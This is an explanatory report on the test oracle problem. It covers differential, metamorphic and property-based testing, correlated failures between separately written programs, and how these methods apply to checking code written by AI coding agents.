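# The test oracle problem: checking AI-written code by differential, metamorphic and property-based testing

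## What is a test oracle, and when is there none?

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaves as it should. A test oracle is the means of making that judgment. It can be a table of known answers, a second program that does the same job, a formula, or a person reading the output. Finding an oracle is often difficult because people write many programs to get answers they do not have. This difficulty is called the test oracle problem. Since around 1980, researchers have developed ways to test programs without known answers, and the spread of AI systems that write code has given those methods a new use.

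### The parts of a test

A test runs a program on an input and judges the output. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester works out the expected output, runs the program, and treats any difference between the expected and actual output as a fault. In this account, the oracle both predicts the output and makes the comparison. A computer can usually make the comparison easily, but the prediction is harder because anything that predicts the right output for every input has already solved the problem the program was meant to solve.

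Generating inputs and running the program on them is easy by contrast. A computer can do both a million times overnight, but without an automatic oracle, a person has to check all the outputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that researchers have studied automatic input generation for nearly four decades and made large advances, but that none of these determines whether the outputs are right.

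For example, a program might read a list of roads with their lengths and return the length of the shortest route between two towns. To find the shortest route from A to D, it could be given four roads: A–B (length 2), B–C (2), A–C (5) and C–D (1). The two possible routes are A–B–C–D, with length 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and A–C–D, with length 5 + 1 = 6, so the correct output is 5. If the programmer had mistakenly made the program pick the route with the fewest roads, it would choose A–C–D and return 6.

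On a map this small, anyone can find the fault by checking the routes by hand. On a national map with millions of road segments, the same fault might turn 412 kilometres into 415, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the result. The fault also doesn't show on every input. Even on the small map, the faulty program gives the right length for four of the six pairs of towns, because the route with the fewest roads is often also the shortest.

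### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by the computer scientist William Howden. The tester Michael Bolton, on his site DevelopSense, quotes a later survey in which Howden wrote that testing requires "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". Howden accepted tables, hand calculations, simulated results and informal descriptions of the requirements, but he assumed that the tester has some such mechanism.

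Elaine Weyuker challenged that assumption in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one is possible in theory but determining the correct output is too difficult in practice. Most real cases are of the second kind. For example, a person could in theory check a route across a country by hand, but it would take years.

Weyuker sorted these programs into three classes. Programs in the first class are written to find an unknown answer; Barr and colleagues quote her as saying that nobody would need to write them if the answer were known. Programs in the second produce too much output for anyone to check all of it, even if any single line would be easy to check. In the third, the tester has an oracle and trusts it, but has misunderstood the task and so checks the program against the wrong specification. A specification is any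 statement, formal or informal, of what a program should do. Someone who thinks that "shortest" means "fewest roads" will expect 6 from the route program and pass the faulty version, and more tests by the same person will not help.

"Non-testable" is a slightly misleading word, since Weyuker explains in her own paper how much a tester can still do. Testers can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. If a program reports the total assets of a large company as $300, it has a fault. Her other example is the sine of 42°. The sine rises steadily between 0° and 90°, and most people who test numerical software remember that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is about 0.7071, so sin 42° must lie between those values. The curve also bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line joining the two known points, which raises the lower bound to about 0.6657. The true value is about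 0.6691. A tester using these bounds would reject an output of 0.6 but accept 0.68, which is also wrong.

A partial oracle is a way to recognise some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. A tester who read Bolton's article gave an example from checking a tool for complicated rule-based calculations. The expert who had promised the expected results was slow to deliver them. While waiting, the tester noticed a value that rose where it should have fallen, and totals that left out some of their inputs. The programmers fixed both faults before the expert's figures arrived.

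Bolton goes further and argues that an oracle can only help us recognise a problem, never establish correctness. That seems too strong for a single run, since a tester can know that 5 is the right answer for the four-road map. But he is right about a program as a whole, because any set of tests leaves nearly all possible inputs untried.

### False alarms and misses

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle formally. They call anything that can affect the program's behaviour a stimulus, including settings and database contents as well as explicit inputs. A response is anything the tester can observe, including running time and power consumption. A test oracle D is a partial function from sequences of stimuli and responses to true or false, where "true" means the behaviour is acceptable. For a program that squares its input, D maps "input 3, output 9" to true and "input 3, output 10" to false.

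Because D is a partial function, it may give no verdict on some sequences. For example, a table of known distances for fifty pairs of towns can't be used to check the distance for a fifty-first pair. A partial oracle in Weyuker's sense can be limited in a different way. It may give a verdict on every output, but "true" means only that the output is not absurd.

Barr and colleagues describe an oracle's errors by comparing it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. Nobody has G except in trivial cases. A real oracle can raise a false alarm, reporting a fault when the behaviour is correct, or miss a fault by passing behaviour that is wrong.

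*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives a simple example of a false alarm, in which a test fails because the program returns 1.3334 instead of 1⅓, even though 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application. The route program can also trigger a false alarm. If the road A–C is shortened to 4, both routes from A to D have length 5, so a check that requires the towns A, B, C, D in that order will reject a correct program that returns A, C, D. A check that only requires the output to be a positive number produces a miss, because it accepts the wrong answer 6.

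Staats and colleagues say that most oracles in use are designed to avoid false alarms, but that few avoid missing faults, because an oracle commonly checks only part of a program's output or internal state. Either kind of error is easy to avoid if the other does not matter. For example, an oracle that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, but it also misses every fault.

Researchers use the terms "sound" and "complete" for these virtues, but not consistently. Barr and colleagues and Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that it has no misses. They call it complete if it passes everything correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it raises no false alarms. Writers on conformance testing, which checks an implementation against a formal model, often use "sound" for a test suite that never fails a correct implementation, which is the property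 the other two groups call completeness. The rest of this report uses "false alarm" and "miss" instead, because they don't have this double meaning.

Whether a missed bug or a false alarm is worse depends on how the checker is used. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer that OpenAI trained. For the version that engineers see, they accepted more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. For the checks they use while training a model to write code, they prefer the opposite balance.

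### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the verdict. The largest group, with 317, deals with specified oracles, which take the verdict from a formal specification. For the route program, such a specification could be that the output is the length of some route from start to destination and that no route is shorter. This is exact and complete, but checking that no route is shorter means ruling out every other route. Barr and colleagues also remark that most testers in industry have no formal specification, so those testers can't use the kind of oracle that has been studied most.

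Derived oracles (245 publications) check the program against something else available, such as an earlier version, a separate implementation, the documentation, or the program's own behaviour on other inputs. Implicit oracles (76) rely on knowledge that applies to nearly all software, chiefly that a crash is a fault. They take almost no effort to set up. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs, usually depends on them. The last 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge. Researchers try to reduce that work, for instance by cutting the number of test cases or making the inputs realistic enough for a person to interpret.

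A recent project gives some idea of how many defects an implicit oracle misses. For *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had Anthropic's Claude write a small operating system and the compiler that builds it, then recovered from the transcript 113 defects that Claude had found and fixed in the system. Of these, 45 produced no error message. In one, integer addition in the system's scripting language returned 0, so a program that was meant to count upwards ran forever. The crash handlers registered nothing, but a test exposed the defect because it was waiting for a specific line of text that never appeared. This was one session with one model, so the proportion may not carry over to other projects, but the route program's 6 is also a silent fault.

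Three methods occupy much of the ground between a full specification and a watch for crashes:

- Differential testing requires at least one other implementation of the same specification, which the tester runs on the same inputs, examining every disagreement. (A program that someone writes separately to serve as this comparison is a pseudo-oracle, Weyuker's own main recommendation.)
- Metamorphic testing requires a relation that must hold between the outputs of one program on two or more related inputs.
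- Property-based testing requires a condition that must hold for all valid inputs, and a generator, which is code that produces random valid inputs in search of a counterexample.

None of them requires the tester to know the right output for any particular input.

### Code that outruns its reviewers

For most of the history of software, the people who wrote a program could also read it, and reading caught some of the errors that testing missed. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision, make this harder to rely on. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, but pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for review, rose by only 65%, and releases of finished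 software by 20%. The paper attributes the smaller increases at the later stages to work that still depends on people, including review.

Code review has slowed down. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 655 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were still catching much of what they had caught before. Hiring more reviewers would only partly help, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Meanwhile, some employers are pushing for more output, such as the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which has committed to doubling the number of merged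 pull requests per engineer.

One response is to let the AI do the checking. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But an agent, like Weyuker's tester, can misunderstand the task. Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that if the same agent interprets the specification, writes the program and chooses the expected outputs, a single misreading can affect all three, and every test will pass.

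More reviewers would not solve everything, because some AI-written code is too hard for its reviewers to judge. Only 26% of the respondents in Kerner's report were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Even a reviewer who follows every line of a program may be unable to tell whether its output is right. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) describes this problem for AI-written simulations: a wave simulation can run without an error and still produce interference patterns that no real wave would form, and a particle simulation can finish normally while violating the conservation of momentum. Nobody has a reference answer to compare such a simulation with. But a tester can add up the particles' momentum before and after, and if the two sums differ where no outside force acts, the program is wrong.

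## What does a disagreement between two implementations reveal?

In differential testing, a computer generates valid inputs, runs every available implementation of the same specification on each one, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, it saves the input for a person to examine. With three or more implementations, the tester can also suspect those whose outputs are in the minority.

If the specification allows exactly one output for a given input, two programs that return different outputs can't both be right, so at least one has a fault. If they return the same output, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way, and the comparison can't distinguish these cases. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that the programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. A majority vote among several implementations depends on the same assumption, because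 its result is wrong whenever most of them share an error.

For the route program, a second implementation is easy to write. It can list every route that visits no town twice, add up the lengths and return the smallest total. From A to D it returns 5, while the faulty program returns 6, so one of them must be wrong. The tester can find out which by checking that the route A–B–C–D has length 5, which means 6 can't be the shortest length. The programs also disagree on A to C (4 against 5). If a third programmer had also taken "shortest" to mean "fewest roads", a majority vote among the three programs would pick the wrong answer for A to D. The simple program would never finish on a national map, so it can't expose faults that appear only on large inputs.

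### From pseudo-oracles to differential testing

Writing a pseudo-oracle, as Weyuker recommended, adds a good deal to the cost of a project. For some kinds of software, though, other people have already written the second program. Many companies, for instance, make compilers that translate programs written in the language C into instructions a machine can run. A tester can compile the same program with several of these compilers, run the results and compare what they print.

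In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes how he and his colleagues used differential testing at the computer maker Digital. He does not cite Weyuker, and later researchers credit him with the term "differential testing". He argued that evaluating test results by hand is slow, but a computer can run millions of tests. For usable software, very few of those tests produce a difference between implementations, so people need to examine only those few.

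Much of the work went into generating good inputs. A string of random characters rarely gets past the first stage of a compiler, so McKeeman defined seven levels of input quality, from random characters up to C programs that compile, run and print enough for a difference to show. Even simple inputs could cause failures. The number 1E1000 crashed one compiler, and 10,000 nested parentheses crashed a server.

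McKeeman also had to deal with false alarms. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two correct compilers can produce different results from the same program. Whenever his system found a difference, it generated the program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if a check failed. It then shortened the surviving programs by deleting a statement or simplifying an expression and testing whether the problem remained. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, and often took 10,000 or more compilations.

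McKeeman thought differential testing was best suited to software that already has few known errors. A team with a long list of unfixed bugs gains little from finding more, and random tests will hit the same bug repeatedly until someone fixes it.

### Csmith and C compilers

The best-known application is Csmith, a generator of random C programs built at the University of Utah and described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). Csmith avoids nearly all false alarms by controlling what goes into each program. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which the program no longer has any meaning and the compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, where the compiler may choose among several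 options. If a test program depends on either, two correct compilers can disagree, so the disagreement is not evidence of a bug.

Csmith rules out some of these hazards by construction, for example by giving every variable an initial value. For others, it tracks what each pointer might point to and which variables each expression reads and writes as the program grows, and it throws away any new fragment that would create a conflict. Where this analysis is not enough, it adds checks to the generated program, such as wrappers around arithmetic that could overflow. Each program prints a checksum, one number computed from the final values of its global variables. If the same program prints different checksums when compiled with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, there is a compiler bug.

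Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. They reported 202 bugs in LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler, and 79 in GCC, whose developers classed 25 of them as serious enough to block a release. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of two small variables, so that the compiled program treated 1 as greater than 255. The group roughly estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

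The Csmith researchers also ran one million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM, at five optimisation levels each, which took 20 machines about a week and a half. Across these versions, the crash rate fell at least a thousandfold for both compilers. This overstates the improvement for ordinary code, perhaps by a lot, because compiler developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith's programs triggered. The researchers could report how often the compilers produced wrong code but not how many bugs caused it, because they had no automatic way to trace a failing program to its bug.

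Software teams often judge tests by code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute. Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that Csmith's random programs reached little compiler code that the existing tests had missed. Adding 10,000 of these programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of lines executed only from 75.13% to 75.58%, and for Clang from 74.54% to 74.69%. The random programs were finding bugs mostly in code that the old tests had already run, but without the combinations of values and features that made it fail.

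Tests of CompCert with Csmith help show how far agreement between compilers can be trusted. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith exposed six wrong-code bugs in the front end, which the proof did not cover. It also exposed a mistake in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number, although a tool that ran after the compiler caught the bad values. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. About six years of processor time spent testing the version under development in early 2011 found no wrong-code bugs.

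Csmith found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler tested, including several commercial ones within a few hours each, so its failure to find any in CompCert is good evidence that CompCert was much more reliable on the kind of programs Csmith generates. Those programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the result gives no evidence about CompCert's reliability on those features.

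### OpFuzz and SMT solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula can be true. If a whole number x must be greater than 1 and less than 3, the solver should return "sat", for satisfiable, because x can be 2. If x must be greater than 1 and less than 2, it should return "unsat". Many software verification tools depend on these results, so a wrong one can lead a tool to approve a faulty program.

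Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, tested the solvers Z3 and CVC4 with OpFuzz, a 212-line tool. OpFuzz takes an existing formula and swaps one operator for another of a matching type, such as "equals" for "greater than", so the new formula is still well formed. It does this a few hundred times for each starting formula and gives the new formulas to both solvers.

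In one year they reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819 as unique and fixed 685. Most of the confirmed bugs could be detected without comparing solvers. Crashes accounted for 501, and in another 102 cases the solver returned "sat" with values that did not satisfy the formula, which the solvers' own checking options can detect. Comparison was essential for the 184 soundness bugs, in which a solver gave the wrong verdict. These were under a quarter of the confirmed bugs, but they are the most dangerous kind, and 184 is a large number for software this mature. Before the recent wave of automated testing, Z3's public records showed fewer than 150 soundness bugs in over three years, and CVC4's fewer than 50 in over eight.

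With only two solvers, a tester can't use a vote to decide which is wrong, but can often find out in the same way as with the route of length 5. A solver that answers "sat" can usually supply values for the variables. The testing tool in *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) substitutes those values into the formula. If the formula evaluates to true, the solver that answered "unsat" is wrong.

OpFuzz can make only a finite number of variants of a formula, but its successor, TypeFuzz, also generates new expressions and so has no such limit. By September 2022, the Yin-Yang project, which develops both tools, had listed 463 soundness bugs in Z3, CVC4 and CVC4's successor, cvc5. The project also includes Semantic Fusion, which can test a single solver because it constructs formulas whose answers are known in advance.

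### Frankencerts and secure connections

When a browser opens a secure connection using the TLS protocol, the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. A certificate authority has signed it, and often a higher authority has signed that authority's own certificate, and so on up to one the browser already trusts. The software must check the whole chain and accept or reject it. If it accepts a forged certificate, an attacker can impersonate the website.

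In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, then randomly recombined their parts into "frankencerts". A frankencert has the right format but may break the rules in ways that no real certificate does. Csmith has to avoid invalid programs, but invalid certificates are useful here because rejection is a proper result that the tester can compare across implementations.

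Brubaker and colleagues ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through the implementations, which disagreed on 62,022 of them. Grouping these by the answer or error code each implementation gave left 208 distinct discrepancies. They then read the source code and traced the 208 to 15 root causes, so the number of discrepancies is a poor guide to the number of bugs. Some of the bugs were serious. The library MatrixSSL, for example, accepted an old type of certificate without checking whether its owner was allowed to issue others. Anyone who owned a valid certificate of that type could have issued a fake one for any website.

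Every disagreement reflects a real difference between implementations, which is why the paper describes differential testing as having no false positives. But a tester is looking for faults. A few of the discrepancies came from choices that the standard leaves open, so treating them as faults would be a false alarm.

The frankencerts also produced a case in which the majority was wrong. A certificate authority can let a lower authority issue certificates on the condition that no further authority comes between that lower authority and the final certificate in the chain. In some test chains, the final certificate itself belonged to an authority. The standard explicitly allows this, but six of the eight libraries rejected these chains. GnuTLS accepted them because it followed the standard, and MatrixSSL accepted them because it ignored such conditions. A majority vote would have marked GnuTLS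 as wrong, though it was the only library that handled the rule correctly. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated C compilers give the same wrong output, but that evidently doesn't hold in every field.

Testing with eight million frankencerts revealed only 15 causes of disagreement. Chen and Su tried to choose inputs more carefully in *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. Their tool, mucert, starts with about 1,000 real certificates and changes them one at a time. It keeps any change that doesn't reduce the amount of code executed in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, and occasionally keeps one that does. They counted discrepancies as distinct only if the implementations' pattern of acceptance and rejection differed. By that count, they found up to 28 discrepancies with about 1,000 certificates, compared with nine from the eight million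 frankencerts.

That threefold advantage comes from comparing tests of different software versions. When Chen and Su ran 100,000 frankencerts on the same software as their own certificates, they got 13 distinct discrepancies, so mucert found a little over twice as many. Generating certificates also took mucert about two hours in its fastest run, compared with six minutes for the 100,000 frankencerts, but mucert saves time later, when each certificate has to be run through every implementation. Chen and Su had not found a way to exploit any of the discrepancies, and they thought most were probably compatibility problems.

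They also tried a greedy version of mucert that kept only the changes that increased code coverage. It executed as much of OpenSSL as the full version did, but found only three or four distinct discrepancies. OpFuzz's mutated formulas exposed disagreements between solvers even though they raised coverage of the solvers by at most 0.5 percentage points over the starting formulas. In all three fields, coverage was a poor predictor of how many disagreements the tests would find.

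### When every implementation is wrong

Compilers, solvers and certificate checkers are good subjects for differential testing because each has a published standard that all implementations are meant to follow. Each also has several mature implementations, so disagreements are rare enough to investigate. Their outputs are also easy to compare, since they can be reduced to a checksum, a verdict of "sat" or "unsat", or a decision to accept or reject.

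Few programs meet all these conditions. A company's payroll system usually has no counterpart that follows the same rules, so the tester still has to pay for a pseudo-oracle. Comparing outputs can also be awkward. McKeeman printed only a few significant digits of floating-point results, the computer's approximation of decimal numbers, to avoid flagging every difference in rounding.

Even under good conditions, differential testing misses an error that both implementations share. *The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013) gives an example of this with double rounding. Rounding 2.449 directly to one decimal place gives 2.4, but rounding it first to two places gives 2.45, and rounding that to one place gives 2.5. Computers can make the same mistake when they calculate with extra precision and then round again. Cuoq wrote a short C program that multiplied random numbers both ways and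 printed every case where the results differed. It printed none, although it should soon have printed many.

Cuoq first suspected his own program, then tried a second compiler and got the same result. The generated instructions showed that both compilers had reduced the two calculations to one and were comparing the result with itself, so the program could never find a difference. A differential test would have passed both compilers. He noticed the fault only because he knew roughly what the output should look like, which is a partial oracle in Weyuker's sense.

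Cuoq's title says that at least one compiler must get it right, but his example involves only two, the Apple versions of GCC and Clang. He notes that both seem to have used LLVM to generate their instructions, so he may have seen a single bug twice. The example is therefore weaker evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes. It does show that two products with different names may not be independent implementations, and a tester who counts votes needs to know which components they share.

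### Language models as a source of inputs

Csmith is about 40,000 lines long and covers only part of one language. A language model can write programs in almost any language, which makes it an attractive replacement for a hand-built generator, but the early results for C were disappointing. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, report that about 37% of the C programs from one such tool, Fuzz4All, were valid, and that it produced around 16,000 valid programs in 24 hours. Csmith generates about a million programs overnight, nearly all valid. Invalid programs can expose crashes, but comparing their outputs is pointless. Neither Fuzz4All nor WhiteFox, a similar tool, had found a case of GCC or LLVM silently producing wrong code.

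Ni and Li therefore used a model only to prepare functions for the test programs. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects so that each was self-contained and took and returned numbers. They ran the results on random inputs, discarded those that misbehaved and recorded the values that occurred in the rest. This left 553,246 functions and cost $394. An ordinary program then combined the functions into test programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, using the recorded values to keep each program valid after every new connection.

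Testing with LegoFuzz led to reports of 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of which made the compiler silently produce wrong code. One of the GCC bugs dated back to at least 2006. The model-written functions exposed no bugs on their own, so combining them mattered as much as the code the model wrote.

Sun and colleagues divided the work similarly for SMT solvers. When earlier tools had models write formulas directly, about half were invalid. Sun and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write generators from the solvers' documentation, and the generators produced formulas without further help from the model. To repair a generator, their system tried 20 sample expressions, passed any error messages back to the model and repeated this up to ten times. After about ten million test formulas, they had reported 45 bugs, and developers confirmed 43 of them.

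Of the 45 bugs, only four were soundness bugs and 35 were crashes. The model helped mainly by extending testing to new features, as 11 of the bugs involved recent or solver-specific features that existing testing tools could not handle. When only one solver supported a feature, there was no second implementation to compare it with, so Sun and colleagues compared different versions of that solver. This can reveal a fault that a recent change introduced, but not one that has been there from the start.

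Other projects use a model to write a test for a specific suspected bug. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks for possible faults in large programs by reasoning about their code, then has a model write a test to confirm each one. To check a C compiler, the system compiles the test program with that compiler and with GCC, then compares the outputs. It checks a database engine against the established database DuckDB in the same way. In *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), agents turned known LLVM bugs into Rust programs, and the researchers kept a program only if it behaved differently under the faulty and the corrected compiler.

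In both projects, a useless test from the model wastes time but does not count as a bug, because the verdict comes from running the programs. This protection is weaker for C, since a model can easily write a program with undefined behaviour, on which two correct compilers may disagree. Some researchers also want models to judge such disagreements. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) uses a group of agents that rerun the test and look up the relevant part of the specification when JavaScript engines disagree. On past cases, the system missed about one real bug in six (a recall of 0.84) and had a false positive rate of 18%.

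Coding agents have also begun to write the kind of software that these methods test. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote an entire SMT solver. It used random testing to find failing inputs and shortened them automatically to get small examples it could debug. On the one theory it covers, the solver handles nearly as many benchmark problems as Z3 and cvc5. An evaluator who could not follow its code could still compare its verdicts with theirs on millions of formulas.

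## Do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Suppose two programs each fail on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million, and a tester can trust nearly every agreement between them. If both contain the same fault, they fail together on one input in a thousand, and comparing their outputs never reveals it. Two programs have correlated failures when they fail on the same inputs more often than their separate failure rates would predict.

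Engineers first studied correlated failure because they wanted to keep systems running. In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in the 1970s, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Some engineers also wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

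### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first experiment designed to test statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students in advanced computer science classes wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and they accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each version so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

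They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values it computed for each input with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while their separate failure rates suggest that about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

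Versions from different universities failed on the same inputs, so habits that students might pick up in the same classes don't explain the result. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to compute the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if they do, and more than one programmer forgot 180°. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where the first version also failed. But versions that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different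 result when rounding matters. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs.

### The criticism and the reply

Avizienis rejected the result, as did John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

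The critics blamed a casual programming process, weak testing and a small problem. In their own experiment with six versions in six languages, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the versions and found only one pair of identical faults. Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had published no failure rates for their six versions. Knight and Leveson's versions failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, which makes poor workmanship an unlikely explanation.

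Their best evidence is a follow-up led by NASA, which also rejected the hypothesis that separately written versions fail independently. It tested 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and Kelly belonged to the group that analysed the results.

Joseph pointed out that Knight and Leveson had counted any joint failure, even if the versions gave different wrong outputs. They answered that a system with no majority still fails to do its job, which is true of a flight controller. The distinction matters more in testing, where a disagreement is useful. If two route programs return 6 and 7 when the right length is 5, comparing them exposes a fault. For any pair of versions, the number of joint failures is therefore only an upper limit on the number of wrong outputs that comparing them would miss.

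In this experiment the difference was probably small. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values and got the same results. Each value is either true or false, so two versions that get the same value wrong give the same wrong answer.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this one program, and that predictions that assumed independence might be far too optimistic. They did not say that N-version programming was useless. The argument was still going in 2005, when *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, called fault correlation a debatable topic.

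### Hard inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write from a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two programmers work entirely separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the rate of joint failure:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

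If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be only the first term, (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, programs written with no contact between the programmers still fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose that one programmer in ten reads "shortest route" as "fewest roads", that nobody makes any other mistake, and that the two readings give different lengths for 1% of queries. Then θ is 0.1 on those queries and 0 on the rest. An average program fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one query in a thousand, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one query in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. The comparison would also miss these failures because both programs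 return the same wrong length, which is 6 on the four-road map.

A majority vote among three such programs still helps, but much less than it would if they failed independently. The vote fails about once in 3,600 queries, compared with once in 1,000 for a single program. With independent failures, it would fail about once in 330,000. If six programmers in ten misread the word, voting makes things worse, because the majority is wrong on about 65% of the hard queries and a single program is wrong on 60%.

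In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this analysis to teams that deliberately use different development methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure shares for methods A and B, the rate of joint failure is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that programmers who work from a written description tend to misread "shortest", while those who work from solved examples tend to forget that two towns may have no route between them. Programs from the two groups then tend to fail on different inputs, so they fail together less often than independent programs would. Such pairs of methods are hard to find, because two methods can look very different and still make the same inputs hard.

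This may be why Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated C compilers produce the same wrong output, a finding they contrast with Knight and Leveson's. They hypothesize that most compiler bugs occur in steps that work on an intermediate representation, the internal form a compiler translates a program into before improving it. These forms differ a lot between compilers, so a program that is hard for one compiler to handle may be easy for another.

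That explanation fits Littlewood and Miller's formula, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. Different internal designs also do little to prevent shared failures when programmers get a written rule wrong in the same way, as in the six certificate libraries that rejected valid chains.

### Many samples from one model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so repeating a request can produce a different program each time with very little extra effort. Some methods choose a program by agreement among such samples, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call each sample "an independent attempt" in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*. But the samples come from a model with the same training and the same tendencies in interpreting requests, so there is little reason to expect them to fail independently.

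In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) measured how often disagreement between sampled programs reveals an error. They asked 16 models to write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks, then ran the programs on about 1,000 generated inputs per task. Since at least one program is wrong in every disagreement on these tasks, the chance that two programs disagree on an input is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. If programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the error rate must be at least 5%. If they never disagree, this lower bound is zero, which doesn't rule out errors.

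On average, the samples disagreed on 69% of the tasks with errors in one benchmark and 66% in the other, so comparing them missed the errors in about a third of these tasks. Agreement was still some evidence of correctness, because the average error rate in the first benchmark was 30% over all tasks and 19% on tasks where the samples agreed. That is a modest improvement for ten programs, although some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions or faulty reference programs.

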